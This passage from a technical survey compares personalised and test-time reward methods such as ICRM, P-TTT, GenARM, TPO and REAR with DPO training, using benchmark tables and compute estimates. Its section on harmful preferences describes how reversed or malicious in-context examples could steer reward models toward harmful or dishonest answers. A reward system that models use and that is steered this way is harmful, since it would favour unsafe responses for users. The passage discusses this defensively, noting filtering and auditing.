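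With only five or ten labels from a user, many sets of weights fit almost equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises factorisation methods for ignoring this uncertainty and using a single estimate, and for estimating each user's weights without using what other users have in common. The first criticism applies only partly to PReF, which uses the uncertainty to choose its questions but then scores answers with one set of weights.

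Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, address the second problem by learning where a new user's weights should start. Their method, meta reward modelling, trains in two loops:

1. The inner loop takes some of one user's labels and moves the weights a single gradient step away from a shared starting point.
2. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the same user's remaining labels, and adjusts both the starting point and the base rewards so that the next single step will work better.

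The outer loop also gives more weight to users with high losses, so that training doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. Two base rewards were enough in the experiments, and adding more made little difference.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on labels from real people. PRISM has 1,287 participants with about six conversations each, after the researchers dropped those with fewer. The Reddit TLDR data come from 40 annotators who compared summaries. Unseen annotators, who played no part in training, supplied 50 labels each for adaptation. The table shows accuracy averaged over all users:

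| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 training labels per user | Reddit, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One shared model trained on this data | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe, separate weights for each user | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Meta reward modelling, same Skywork model | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Meta reward modelling, newer Skywork model | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

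Training one shared model on the right kind of data adds about 5 points, and adapting it to individuals adds only 0.5 to 1.2 more with the same underlying Skywork model. The gains in the last row are larger, partly because it uses a newer model. On PRISM, none of the earlier personalised methods in the study clearly beat the shared model.

Meta reward modelling did slightly better than versions without its special features on the PRISM users it served worst. For the bottom tenth of unseen users, it scored 37.9%, compared with 36.1% without the learned starting point. Luck could explain much of why these scores fall below 50%, so they may not mean that the model has these users' preferences backwards. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test pairs, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%.

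### Examples in the prompt

The methods described so far summarise a user in a few weights. Another approach puts the user's labelled pairs in the reward model's input, before the answer it scores. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to work this way and called the method in-context reward modelling (ICRM).

For each response, the model outputs two numbers instead of one: a utility and a confidence. The difference between two responses' utilities gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability p that the user prefers the first. The confidences determine a second quantity, the concentration κ. Together they define a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over values between 0 and 1:

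Beta( pκ, (1 − p)κ )

The distribution represents the model's uncertainty about the probability itself. When p is 0.8 and κ is 5, the distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Raising κ to 50 reduces the standard deviation to 0.06 without changing the mean. The ranking of two responses depends only on p.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = −E[log z] + (λ/N) × KL( Beta(pκ, (1 − p)κ) ‖ uniform )

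Here z is a draw from the Beta distribution, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and λ is a constant. The first part rewards the model for predicting the label. The second penalises it for moving away from the uniform distribution, which represents having no information, and this penalty shrinks as N grows.

Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a larger lead for the chosen response always reduces the loss, so the ideal lead is infinite. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss has a single best value below certainty:

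p = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

At the chosen λ of 0.1, this is 91.7% for one example and 99.4% for 16. The proof assumes that p and κ can take any value for each pair, which is not true of a real network's outputs.

One study trained a 4-billion-parameter model with 1 to 16 examples in each prompt, then tested it on RM-Bench with prompt examples from the same domain as the test pairs.

| Model | Examples | Chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | Average |
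|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM | 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| ICRM | 4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| ICRM | 16 | 64.5 | 92.4 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| ICRM | 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| Static Bradley-Terry model | 0 | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

ICRM's average score on RM-Bench rises by 10.3 points between 1 and 64 examples, and its Chat score rises by 21.9. But a static Bradley-Terry reward model from Skywork scores 70.2 without any examples. ICRM needs 64 examples to score 0.6 points higher, and that lead is smaller than the variation of about a point in its average between draws of examples. RM-Bench applies one standard of correctness to everybody, so a static model can learn it in training, whereas ICRM has to infer it again from each prompt. Adding examples to the static model's input lowered its score to 67.8, so the ability to use them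 comes from ICRM's training.

Unlike a static model, whose ranking doesn't depend on the user, ICRM can adapt when the standard for preferring a response changes. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on two datasets about helpfulness, honesty and harm, so that the examples favoured the worse response. With enough examples, ICRM matched the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs.

Another test used moral dilemmas and reversed only some of the labels. If 30% of the examples are reversed, the model should follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. It missed the target share by an average of about 10 percentage points with eight examples and 8 points with 64 examples. The model seems to track the share this closely because of the penalty in the loss. In a similar test on safety data with 32 examples, the error was 10 points with the penalty and 25 without it.

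### Updating weights inside the network

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward models given a user's examples in the prompt can largely ignore which response the user preferred. They took test pairs that such a model ranked correctly and swapped the labels on some of the user's examples. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other test response. A model that had inferred the user's preference should then reverse its ranking, but the in-context models did so in only 14% of cases on average.

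With the examples, one model's accuracy on its training pairs in a two-user dataset rose from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions appear among the examples, instead of comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones. Telling a model to pay attention to the labels raised the share of reversals from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

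Their own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), takes the examples out of the prompt and writes them into the network. Some layers contain a matrix W that turns a vector of internal activations, k, into the layer's output. For each labelled pair, P-TTT changes this matrix:

W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

The vectors k_chosen and k_rejected are the activations at the last token of each response. The vector v comes from the reward head and, after training, points in a direction that raises the score. The step size η is 0.5. The update is a gradient step, but its formula is simple enough to evaluate directly, without the backward pass through the network that fine-tuning requires.

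In a simplified model with a single updated layer, the update changes a new response's score by an amount proportional to

k_new · ( k_chosen − k_rejected )

This has the same form as Razin and colleagues' formula for a training step on an explicit reward model, so the score again rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one.

Suppose k_chosen is (1, 0) and k_rejected is (0, 1). Two new responses, A and B, have activations of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9), so their dot products with k_chosen − k_rejected are 0.5 and −0.7. If the other factors multiply to 0.5, A's score rises by 0.25 and B's falls by 0.35, which shifts the gap between them by 0.6 in A's favour. If B led by 0.4 before the update, A now leads by 0.2. If the user had labelled the example the other way round, B's lead would have grown by 0.6 to 1.0.

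Wang and colleagues prove that, in the single-layer model, reversing every example always reverses the change exactly. The ranking itself reverses only if the change is larger than the lead the model started with. In the label-reversal test, P-TTT reversed its ranking in 78% of cases.

The in-context models' 14% partly reflects their low accuracy. When users disagree, a model that ignores the examples still ranks about half the pairs correctly by chance, and those rankings don't reverse when the labels do. Examples in a prompt can work, since ICRM, which Wang and colleagues did not include among their baselines, followed reversed labels on up to 89% of pairs. ICRM is a larger model, with 4 billion parameters instead of 0.5 or 1 billion, and could use up to 64 examples instead of four. Its task was also probably easier, because it had to distinguish safe from harmful answers rather than separate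 honesty from helpfulness.

They compared P-TTT with eight other methods on three sets of simulated users. UF-P-2 has two types of user, who choose by UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness or honesty. UF-P-4 adds types who choose by instruction following or truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mixture of ten reward models. Each method received four labelled pairs per user. In each cell, the first figure is for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the second for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

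| Method | How it uses the labels | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | Ignores them | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| In-context examples | Puts them in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| PLUS | Summarises them in words | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| GPO | Turns them into a code | 50.5 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
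| VPL | Turns them into a code | 50.2 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| SPL | Turns them into a code | 52.7 / 50.6 | 58.8 / 59.2 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
| Meta reward modelling | Adjusts weights on base rewards | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT | Updates W to predict text | 50.3 / 50.3 | 52.7 / 52.8 | 50.1 / 49.5 |
| P-TTT | Updates W from preferences | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

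The shared reward model scores almost exactly 50% on UF-P-2, the most a single ranking can achieve when two equally common types of user disagree on every pair. It does better on UF-P-4, where it can match the majority preference on some pairs, so adaptation adds less. P-TTT beats the shared model by about 25 points on UF-P-2 but only 6 on UF-P-4.

In-Place TTT updates the same kind of matrix as P-TTT but does so to predict the next word. Its accuracy stayed near 50% on two of the datasets, so updating the network at test time isn't enough by itself. P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the in-context models because it didn't have to process the examples again for every answer.

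### What simulated users can and can't show

Meta reward modelling beats a shared model by about 20 points on UF-P-2 but by about one point on labels from real people. This is probably because UF-P-2's two simulated user types were designed to disagree, while real annotators agree on many pairs and are inconsistent on others. The real users in PRISM also gave very few labels each, so the method may not have had enough data to learn from.

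Simulated users are useful for testing whether a method can work at all. Researchers know their preferences exactly, so they can check whether a method recovers them, and can reverse a preference while holding everything else fixed. Simulated users can also all label the same pairs. PReF needs this overlap to learn its base rewards, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that real datasets rarely have it. Participants in the original PRISM data didn't label the same prompts, so the team used a language model to add 50 simulated labels per prompt.

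But a simulation can't show how much real people differ, or whether their differences follow the attributes that the researchers chose. UF-P-2 has only two types of user, and the same two appear in training and testing. A method can therefore succeed by classifying each user as one of two known types. A real user may have a mixture of tastes that nobody in the training data shared, or may change their mind from day to day. Cai and colleagues note that their method, too, assumes fixed preferences.

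Some simulated users are implausible. One of the ten personas in the HyRe experiments is a one-year-old boy who spends his time "playing, sleeping, and learning to walk". A language model can produce 200 preference pairs for him, but they can't be checked against the judgments of a real infant.

Results for the same method also differ widely between simulations. VPL nearly matches PReF on Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users but does no better than guessing on UF-P-2. Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers build the simulated users and set up the competing methods, so a method's rank in one simulation is weak evidence of how well it would serve real people. The test with 28 volunteers is still the most direct evidence, but it covered only one method.

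### Adapting to harmful preferences

None of these update rules distinguishes a harmless preference from a harmful one. ICRM's 89% came from examples that favoured more harmful or dishonest responses. P-TTT's symmetry holds for examples on any topic, so labels that favour dangerous answers move the scores as far as the opposite labels would.

HyRe can only give weight to preferences that some head already has, but this may not protect much against harmful ones. On RewardBench's pairs about offensive requests, the best and worst of the 100 heads differ by 100 percentage points in accuracy, so at least one head prefers the refusal in every pair and at least one prefers compliance in every pair. A few reversed labels could shift most of the weight to heads that prefer compliance. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that malicious examples could steer the model towards harmful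 preferences. They recommend filtering the examples, and note that developers can log and audit both the examples and the resulting weights.

A milder risk is that a model fitted too closely to a person's past choices will reinforce their biases and show them fewer other views. Cai and colleagues raise this concern and acknowledge that their method enforces no safety limits. They suggest combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe answers. Hong and colleagues also recommend safety filters that stay active whatever preferences the examples express.

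## Generated answers from test-time methods and from DPO-trained models

In most of the tests described so far, a scorer ranked existing texts. To compare test-time methods with DPO on new text, researchers start with two copies of the same language model. They keep one frozen and guide it with a reward, and they train the other with DPO. A judge, usually a stronger language model, then compares the two copies' answers.

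### Steering one token at a time

Best-of-N uses the reward model only once the answers are complete. Token-by-token reweighting uses a reward at every step of the writing. The language model gives each possible next token a log-probability, and the method adds a weighted reward to it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the general rule as

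score(y_t) = log π_ref( y_t | x, y_<t ) + w · r( x, y_≤t )

Here y_<t is the text so far, y_≤t is the same text with the candidate token added, and w is the weight on the reward. Exponentiating the scores and normalizing them gives a tilted distribution over the next token, with w in place of 1/β.

Suppose the text so far is "He decided to", and the language model gives "smile", "steal" and "wait" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If their rewards are 2, 0 and 1, reweighting with w = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.18 and 0.29.

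ARGS (2024) takes these rewards from an ordinary reward model, which has to score a fragment such as "He decided to steal" before the next words show whether he steals money or a glance at the clock. Ordinary reward models learn only from complete responses, so their training doesn't determine what score a fragment should get. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found little correlation between the scores of partial responses, a third of the full length, and the scores of the finished texts, even when the fragment ended at a natural break in meaning.

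Transfer-Q, another early method, takes ten possible next tokens, writes 20 more tokens after each one and scores the results. This is slow, and the reward model usually still scores unfinished text.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, changed the reward model instead. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and its reward for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

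r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r( y_t | x, y_<t )

It trains on ordinary preference pairs, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β_r r(x, chosen) − β_r r(x, rejected) )

This is the DPO loss without the reference model. The labels still apply to whole responses, but because the score is a sum over tokens, training has to divide it among them. In one of the paper's examples, two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you differ in only a few words. The trained model gave higher rewards to "respect" and "kind" than to "ignore" and "cruel".

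GenARM then picks each token with probability proportional to

π_ref( y_t | x, y_<t ) · π_r( y_t | x, y_<t )^(1/β)

This takes one pass through each of the two models per token, and the system writes only one answer.

Xu and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, using an argument close to the one for DPO. But the proof concerns complete responses, and choosing token by token only approximates the tilted distribution over them. Suppose both models give two opening words, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and two endings can follow each word. After A, the language model gives the endings probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, while the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After B, both models give each ending 0.5. With β at 1, only 26% of responses from the tilted distribution open with A, because neither of A's endings is likely under both models. GenARM opens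 with A 50% of the time, because its first step uses only the probabilities of the opening words. Chittepu and colleagues point out that an exact rule would have to sum over every possible continuation, which is impractical for any token-level method.

### GenARM, ARGS and DPO

Xu and colleagues first released GenARM in October 2024 and used models from 2023 in their experiments, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The first experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. The researchers trained a DPO model and an autoregressive reward model from it, with one pass over the same preference pairs. GPT-4 compared answers of up to 128 tokens to 300 prompts. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

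| Method | Score against DPO | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |

CARDS builds an answer from short segments and uses an ordinary reward model to accept or reject each one. GenARM was the only method to match DPO. It scored 1.4 points above an even score, which could easily be due to chance because the standard error with 300 prompts is almost 3 points. GenARM scored 69.4% in a direct comparison with ARGS.

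In the second experiment, GenARM used a single 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide frozen Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison methods included the released DPO versions at each size and best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model. AlpacaEval 2 compared each method's answers to 805 prompts with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter model. GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size. It also beat DPO at 7 billion parameters, came close to it at 13 billion, and achieved a little over 70% of DPO's improvement at 70 billion. The small reward model probably limited GenARM at the largest size, where DPO could adjust all the model's parameters. ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers got longer.

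GenARM can also combine several reward models, each with its own exponent, which a developer can change without any training. Changing these exponents is a token-level counterpart to reweighting a reward model's heads. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and varied the balance between them. The resulting answers had better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than those produced by averaging the weights of two DPO-trained models.

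More recent comparisons are less favourable to token-level guidance. Chittepu and colleagues used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. Their test-time systems maximise

r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)

where c is the harm score. They set λ on 2,000 prompts so that average harm stayed just within a chosen limit. The training-based competitors were SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, and Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning.

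On 1,024 test prompts with the Llama model, Safe-RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both outside reward models and GPT-4o-mini. The outside reward models rated best-of-N as more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equally. The comparison with SafeDPO is a little less certain because no public code existed and the researchers had to write their own version.

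The outside reward models scored all three token-level methods as less helpful than the unguided model. ARGS and PARGS did poorly with both kinds of judge. PARGS trains its reward model on fragments but assumes that every fragment of a chosen response is better than the matching fragment of the rejected one. CD-Q, the best of the three, learns to predict the finished answer's reward. The study didn't test GenARM, so the evidence that GenARM matches DPO still comes from the older models.

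### Revising answers from a written critique

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use the reward model to tell the language model how to improve its answer. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. The language model writes five responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The language model reads the best and worst responses and writes a critique of their strengths and weaknesses.
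3. It turns the critique into instructions for improvement.
4. It follows the instructions to write five new responses, which the reward model scores and adds to the pool.

After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring of the 15 responses. For a question about finding water in the desert, the critique praised the best response for describing several methods and called the worst one oversimplified. The instructions that followed were to add more examples and the limitations of each method.

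The comparison with DPO is well controlled. Both systems start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on example answers but not on preferences (the SFT model in the table). For DPO, the researchers sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and used the best and worst, as scored by the reward model FsfairX, as the training pair. TPO used the same reward model at test time. The table also includes Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had far more training.

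| System | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| TPO, 15 responses | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| TPO, 120 responses | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |

Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures a model's win rate against fixed GPT-4 answers. XSTest measures how often a model correctly decides whether to answer or refuse, and MATH-500 measures the share of math problems it solves.

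With 15 responses, TPO leads DPO by 17.4 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but by only 0.7 after the correction for length, so much of the raw lead seems to come from longer answers. The 19-point lead on Arena-Hard may have the same cause, but Li and colleagues report no length-corrected figure that would test this. The 7.8-point lead on MATH-500 is stronger evidence for TPO, because a solution of any length earns credit only if its final answer is right.

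Li and colleagues also report large gains on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts. They measure these gains by average FsfairX score, so a method that picks answers by that score is almost certain to do well. But when a different reward model guided TPO, the FsfairX scores rose even more, which suggests the improvement was not specific to one reward model.

GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers to those from best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to those from best-of-60 in 57.5%. TPO drew only 15 responses, but it also generated critiques and instructions and processed longer prompts. These win rates may also partly reflect answer length.

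TPO only works if the language model can write a useful critique and act on it. When Li and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward scores fell from one round to the next.

### Reweighting a model's response to a stated preference

When a user states a preference in words, the language model's own probabilities can provide a score, without a reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, calculate the probability of each response y twice, once with only the question q in the prompt and once with the preference p as well. They combine the two:

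S(y) = (1 − λ) log π( y | q ) + λ log π( y | q, p )

This score equals log π(y | q) plus λ times the amount by which the preference raises the response's log-probability. With λ at 1, the score is the usual log-probability given the whole prompt. A higher λ gives the preference more weight. The difference between the log-probabilities with and without the preference resembles DPO's implicit reward, but it comes from adding the preference text to the prompt instead of from preference training.

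Suppose a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and adds that they dislike games. One response recommends a points system, and another recommends a study group. The log-probabilities are invented:

| Response | Question only | With the preference | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points system | −50 | −56 | −56 | −170 |
| Study group | −60 | −58 | −58 | −20 |

The preference makes the points system less likely and the study group more likely, but at λ = 1 the points system still scores higher. At λ = 20, the value the researchers used in most experiments, the study group scores much higher.

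They used the score for best-of-16 and for a tree search in which the model writes several versions of each line and continues from those with the highest scores. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison methods included Amulet and Linear Alignment, which adjust token probabilities to fit a stated preference, and a version of best-of-16 in which the same model judges its own answers. PrefEval tests whether a model respects a preference from earlier in the conversation, and Multifaceted Bench tests whether it follows detailed instructions about what the user wants. GPT-4.1 judged the open-ended answers.

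| Method | PrefEval, stated preference | PrefEval, multiple choice | PrefEval, implied preference | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 |
| Best-of-16, self-judged | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| Best-of-16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 |

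REAR helps most when a clear preference is easy to overlook. It adds little on Multifaceted Bench, and it can't recover a preference that barely affects the model's probabilities. With 100 turns of other conversation between the preference and the question, the score for stated preferences was 4.0 for a single answer and only 7.2 with tree search.

With 16 candidates, REAR beat selection by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024 on three of four tasks. Newer Skywork models are much more accurate on RewardBench 2.

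Zhang and colleagues also applied REAR to mathematics, using preferences they wrote themselves. Asking the model to act as a rigorous mathematician and check its work raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% for a single answer to 82.6%. An irrelevant preference, telling the model that it was a creative fiction writer, gave 74.8%. Raising λ, the weight on the preference, improved preference scores but made the answers less helpful in general.

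These experiments show that REAR improves on other test-time methods. None of them included a model trained with DPO on the same preferences, so they don't show how REAR compares with training.

### When training becomes cheaper

Li and colleagues estimate that their DPO run took 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations. TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, which is about 0.013% of the training computation, though they report less than 0.01%. About 7,800 TPO queries therefore use as much computation as the DPO run. The training figure doesn't seem to include sampling five responses for each training prompt. If those responses averaged 500 tokens, sampling them would add roughly 22,000 PFLOPs, and TPO would match the total after about 10,000 queries.

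A similar count works for best-of-N. Let one unit be the computation to write one answer, and assume that training texts are about as long as answers. Training on a text takes about three units, because the backward pass needs twice as much computation as the forward pass. DPO trains on two responses per pair and runs both through the reference model, which takes eight units per pair. One pass over 64,000 pairs therefore takes 512,000 units.

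At test time, best-of-16 writes 15 more answers per query than a DPO-trained model does. If the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring the candidates takes another 16 units, so the extra cost is 31 units per query. Dividing 512,000 by 31 gives a break-even point of about 16,500 queries. If the developer also has to train that reward model on the same pairs, this takes six units per pair and uses up three quarters of the saving. The table gives approximate break-even points in queries:

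| Reward model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already available, small enough to ignore | 171,000 | 34,000 | 8,100 |
| Already available, same size as the language model | 73,000 | 16,500 | 4,000 |
| Same size, and needs training first | 18,000 | 4,100 | 1,000 |

A service that handles a million queries a day would pass even the highest of these figures in about four hours, while a person asking 20 questions a day would take more than four years to reach 34,000. Test-time selection therefore makes most sense for preferences that apply to few queries or change often, such as those of individual users. Training soon takes less total compute for a preference that everyone shares.

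Token-level guidance breaks even much later because it generates only one answer per query. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that guides a 70-billion-parameter language model adds about a tenth of a unit per answer. Even counting the compute used to train the reward model, the saving would last for about 4.7 million queries. But GenARM achieved only part of DPO's improvement at that size.

Counting operations doesn't give the waiting time. Zhang and colleagues measured the time per answer on a machine with eight GPUs:

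| Method | Time relative to a single answer |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16, REAR | 14 |
| Best-of-16, self-judged | 20 |
| Best-of-16, outside reward model | 23.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 31 |
| Tree search, REAR | 48 |
| Amulet | 92 |

Best-of-16 with an outside reward model of similar size requires 32 times as many operations as generating a single answer, but it took only 23.5 times as long. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, which is faster than generating them one by one. Tree search with REAR draws about as many samples as best-of-16 but takes more than three times as long.

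### Test-time selection after DPO

A developer can also train a model with DPO and then select among its answers. In theory, using the same reward for both only shifts the answers further in the same direction. If DPO reaches the tilted distribution, reweighting its responses with the same reward and the same β multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(2r/β), which is the same as halving β. In the earlier example with weak, fair and good responses, this raises the probability of the good response from 0.34 after DPO at β = 1 to 0.66. Selection can add something new if its reward model is more accurate than the preferences the model learned in training, or if training fell short of its optimum.

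Several experiments applied selection to Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which Meta trained with DPO and other methods. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from Zhang and colleagues and from *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which paired the model with Skywork's 2025 reward model of the same size.

| Model | Test-time method | Benchmark | Alone | With the method |
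|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | TPO, 15 responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| 70B | TPO, 15 responses | Arena-Hard | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| 70B | TPO, 15 responses | MATH-500 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| 8B | Best-of-64 | HH-RLHF, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 |
| 8B | Best-of-64 | MMLU-Pro | 44.1 | 52.5 |
| 8B | Best-of-16, REAR | PrefEval, stated preference | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Tree search, REAR | PrefEval, stated preference | 74.6 | 86.4 |

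So test-time methods can still improve answers after preference training. It is less clear whether preference training still helps when a test-time method is used. Before TPO, the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model led the SFT model by 14.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.6 on MATH-500. After TPO, the two were within half a point of each other on both. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the Instruct model's lead shrank only from 9.1 points to 6.1. The benefit of training first therefore seems to depend on the benchmark. No experiment here applies selection to a model trained only with DPO and reports the quality of its answers.

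In Lin and Zhang's tests, ARGS raised the 8-billion-parameter model's HH-RLHF score only from 8.03 to 8.12, and it took slightly longer than best-of-64. Their own method, which scored 8.75, inserts a token chosen using the reward model's gradient at points where the language model is uncertain about the next token. It then generates a few versions of the next segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. At their preferred setting, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text in a safety test.

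A DPO-trained model can also guide another model's writing, because its implicit reward can score a partial response. In theory, that score measures how much the text so far has changed the expected final reward. Qiu and colleagues used it to discard weak answers early. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 128 openings. They kept the quarter with the highest scores, giving later tokens less weight, and the model wrote four continuations of each. They repeated this until the answers were complete, then used an ordinary reward model to choose the final one.

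GPT-4 preferred the results to those from best-of-128 in roughly 60% to 65% of comparisons on four datasets, with about the same amount of computation. Starting with eight openings took about 6% of the computation and won 55% of the time, though with 100 prompts per dataset that could be chance. These win rates show that the implicit reward can make selection more efficient, but they do not show that guiding another model works better than generating answers directly with the DPO-trained model.

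Lin and Zhang also saw signs of reward over-optimisation on MMLU-Pro. As they increased N from 2 to 48, best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell, while the reward scores of its answers kept rising.

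## Whether higher preference accuracy gives better answers

A more accurate reward model should pick better answers. How much better depends on the number of candidates and on which pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on Summarize from Feedback, an OpenAI dataset in which people rated several model-written summaries of the same text. The reward model picked one summary, and the human ratings determined how often its pick won:

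| Selection method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Uniform ensemble | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 example | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 examples | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 examples | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 examples | 63.1% |
| HyRe, 16 examples | 63.5% |

The uniform ensemble beats random choice by 11.4 points, and 16 adaptation examples add another 2.1. With one example, HyRe does worse than the uniform ensemble, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms this baseline holds only with two or more examples. The gain with 16 examples is unlikely to be due to chance, since the paper reports p-values between 10^−16 and 10^−3 across more than 4,000 comparisons. The evidence also comes from human ratings, which makes it more direct than a language model's verdicts would be. However, the summaries already existed, and the comparison doesn't include a DPO-trained model.

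Small gains like this are to be expected, because win rates rise more slowly than accuracy. Suppose a system draws two responses, and the reward model ranks them correctly with probability a, however far apart they are in quality. The better of two random responses beats a third one 2/3 of the time, and the worse one beats it 1/3 of the time. The win rate against a single fresh response is therefore

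a × 2/3 + (1 − a) × 1/3 = (1 + a)/3

With two candidates, raising the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 76% raises this win rate from 56.7% to 58.7%, and a perfect reward model reaches only 66.7%. More candidates allow higher win rates, but the result depends increasingly on how the reward model scores unusual responses.

### Which benchmark scores predict human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether benchmark results predict how useful a reward model is for training. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

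1. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response with a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models.
3. The researchers trained the language model on these pairs with DPO.

They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, together with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days in September 2024. The table compares the resulting scores with each reward model's average accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following:

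| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the original language model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
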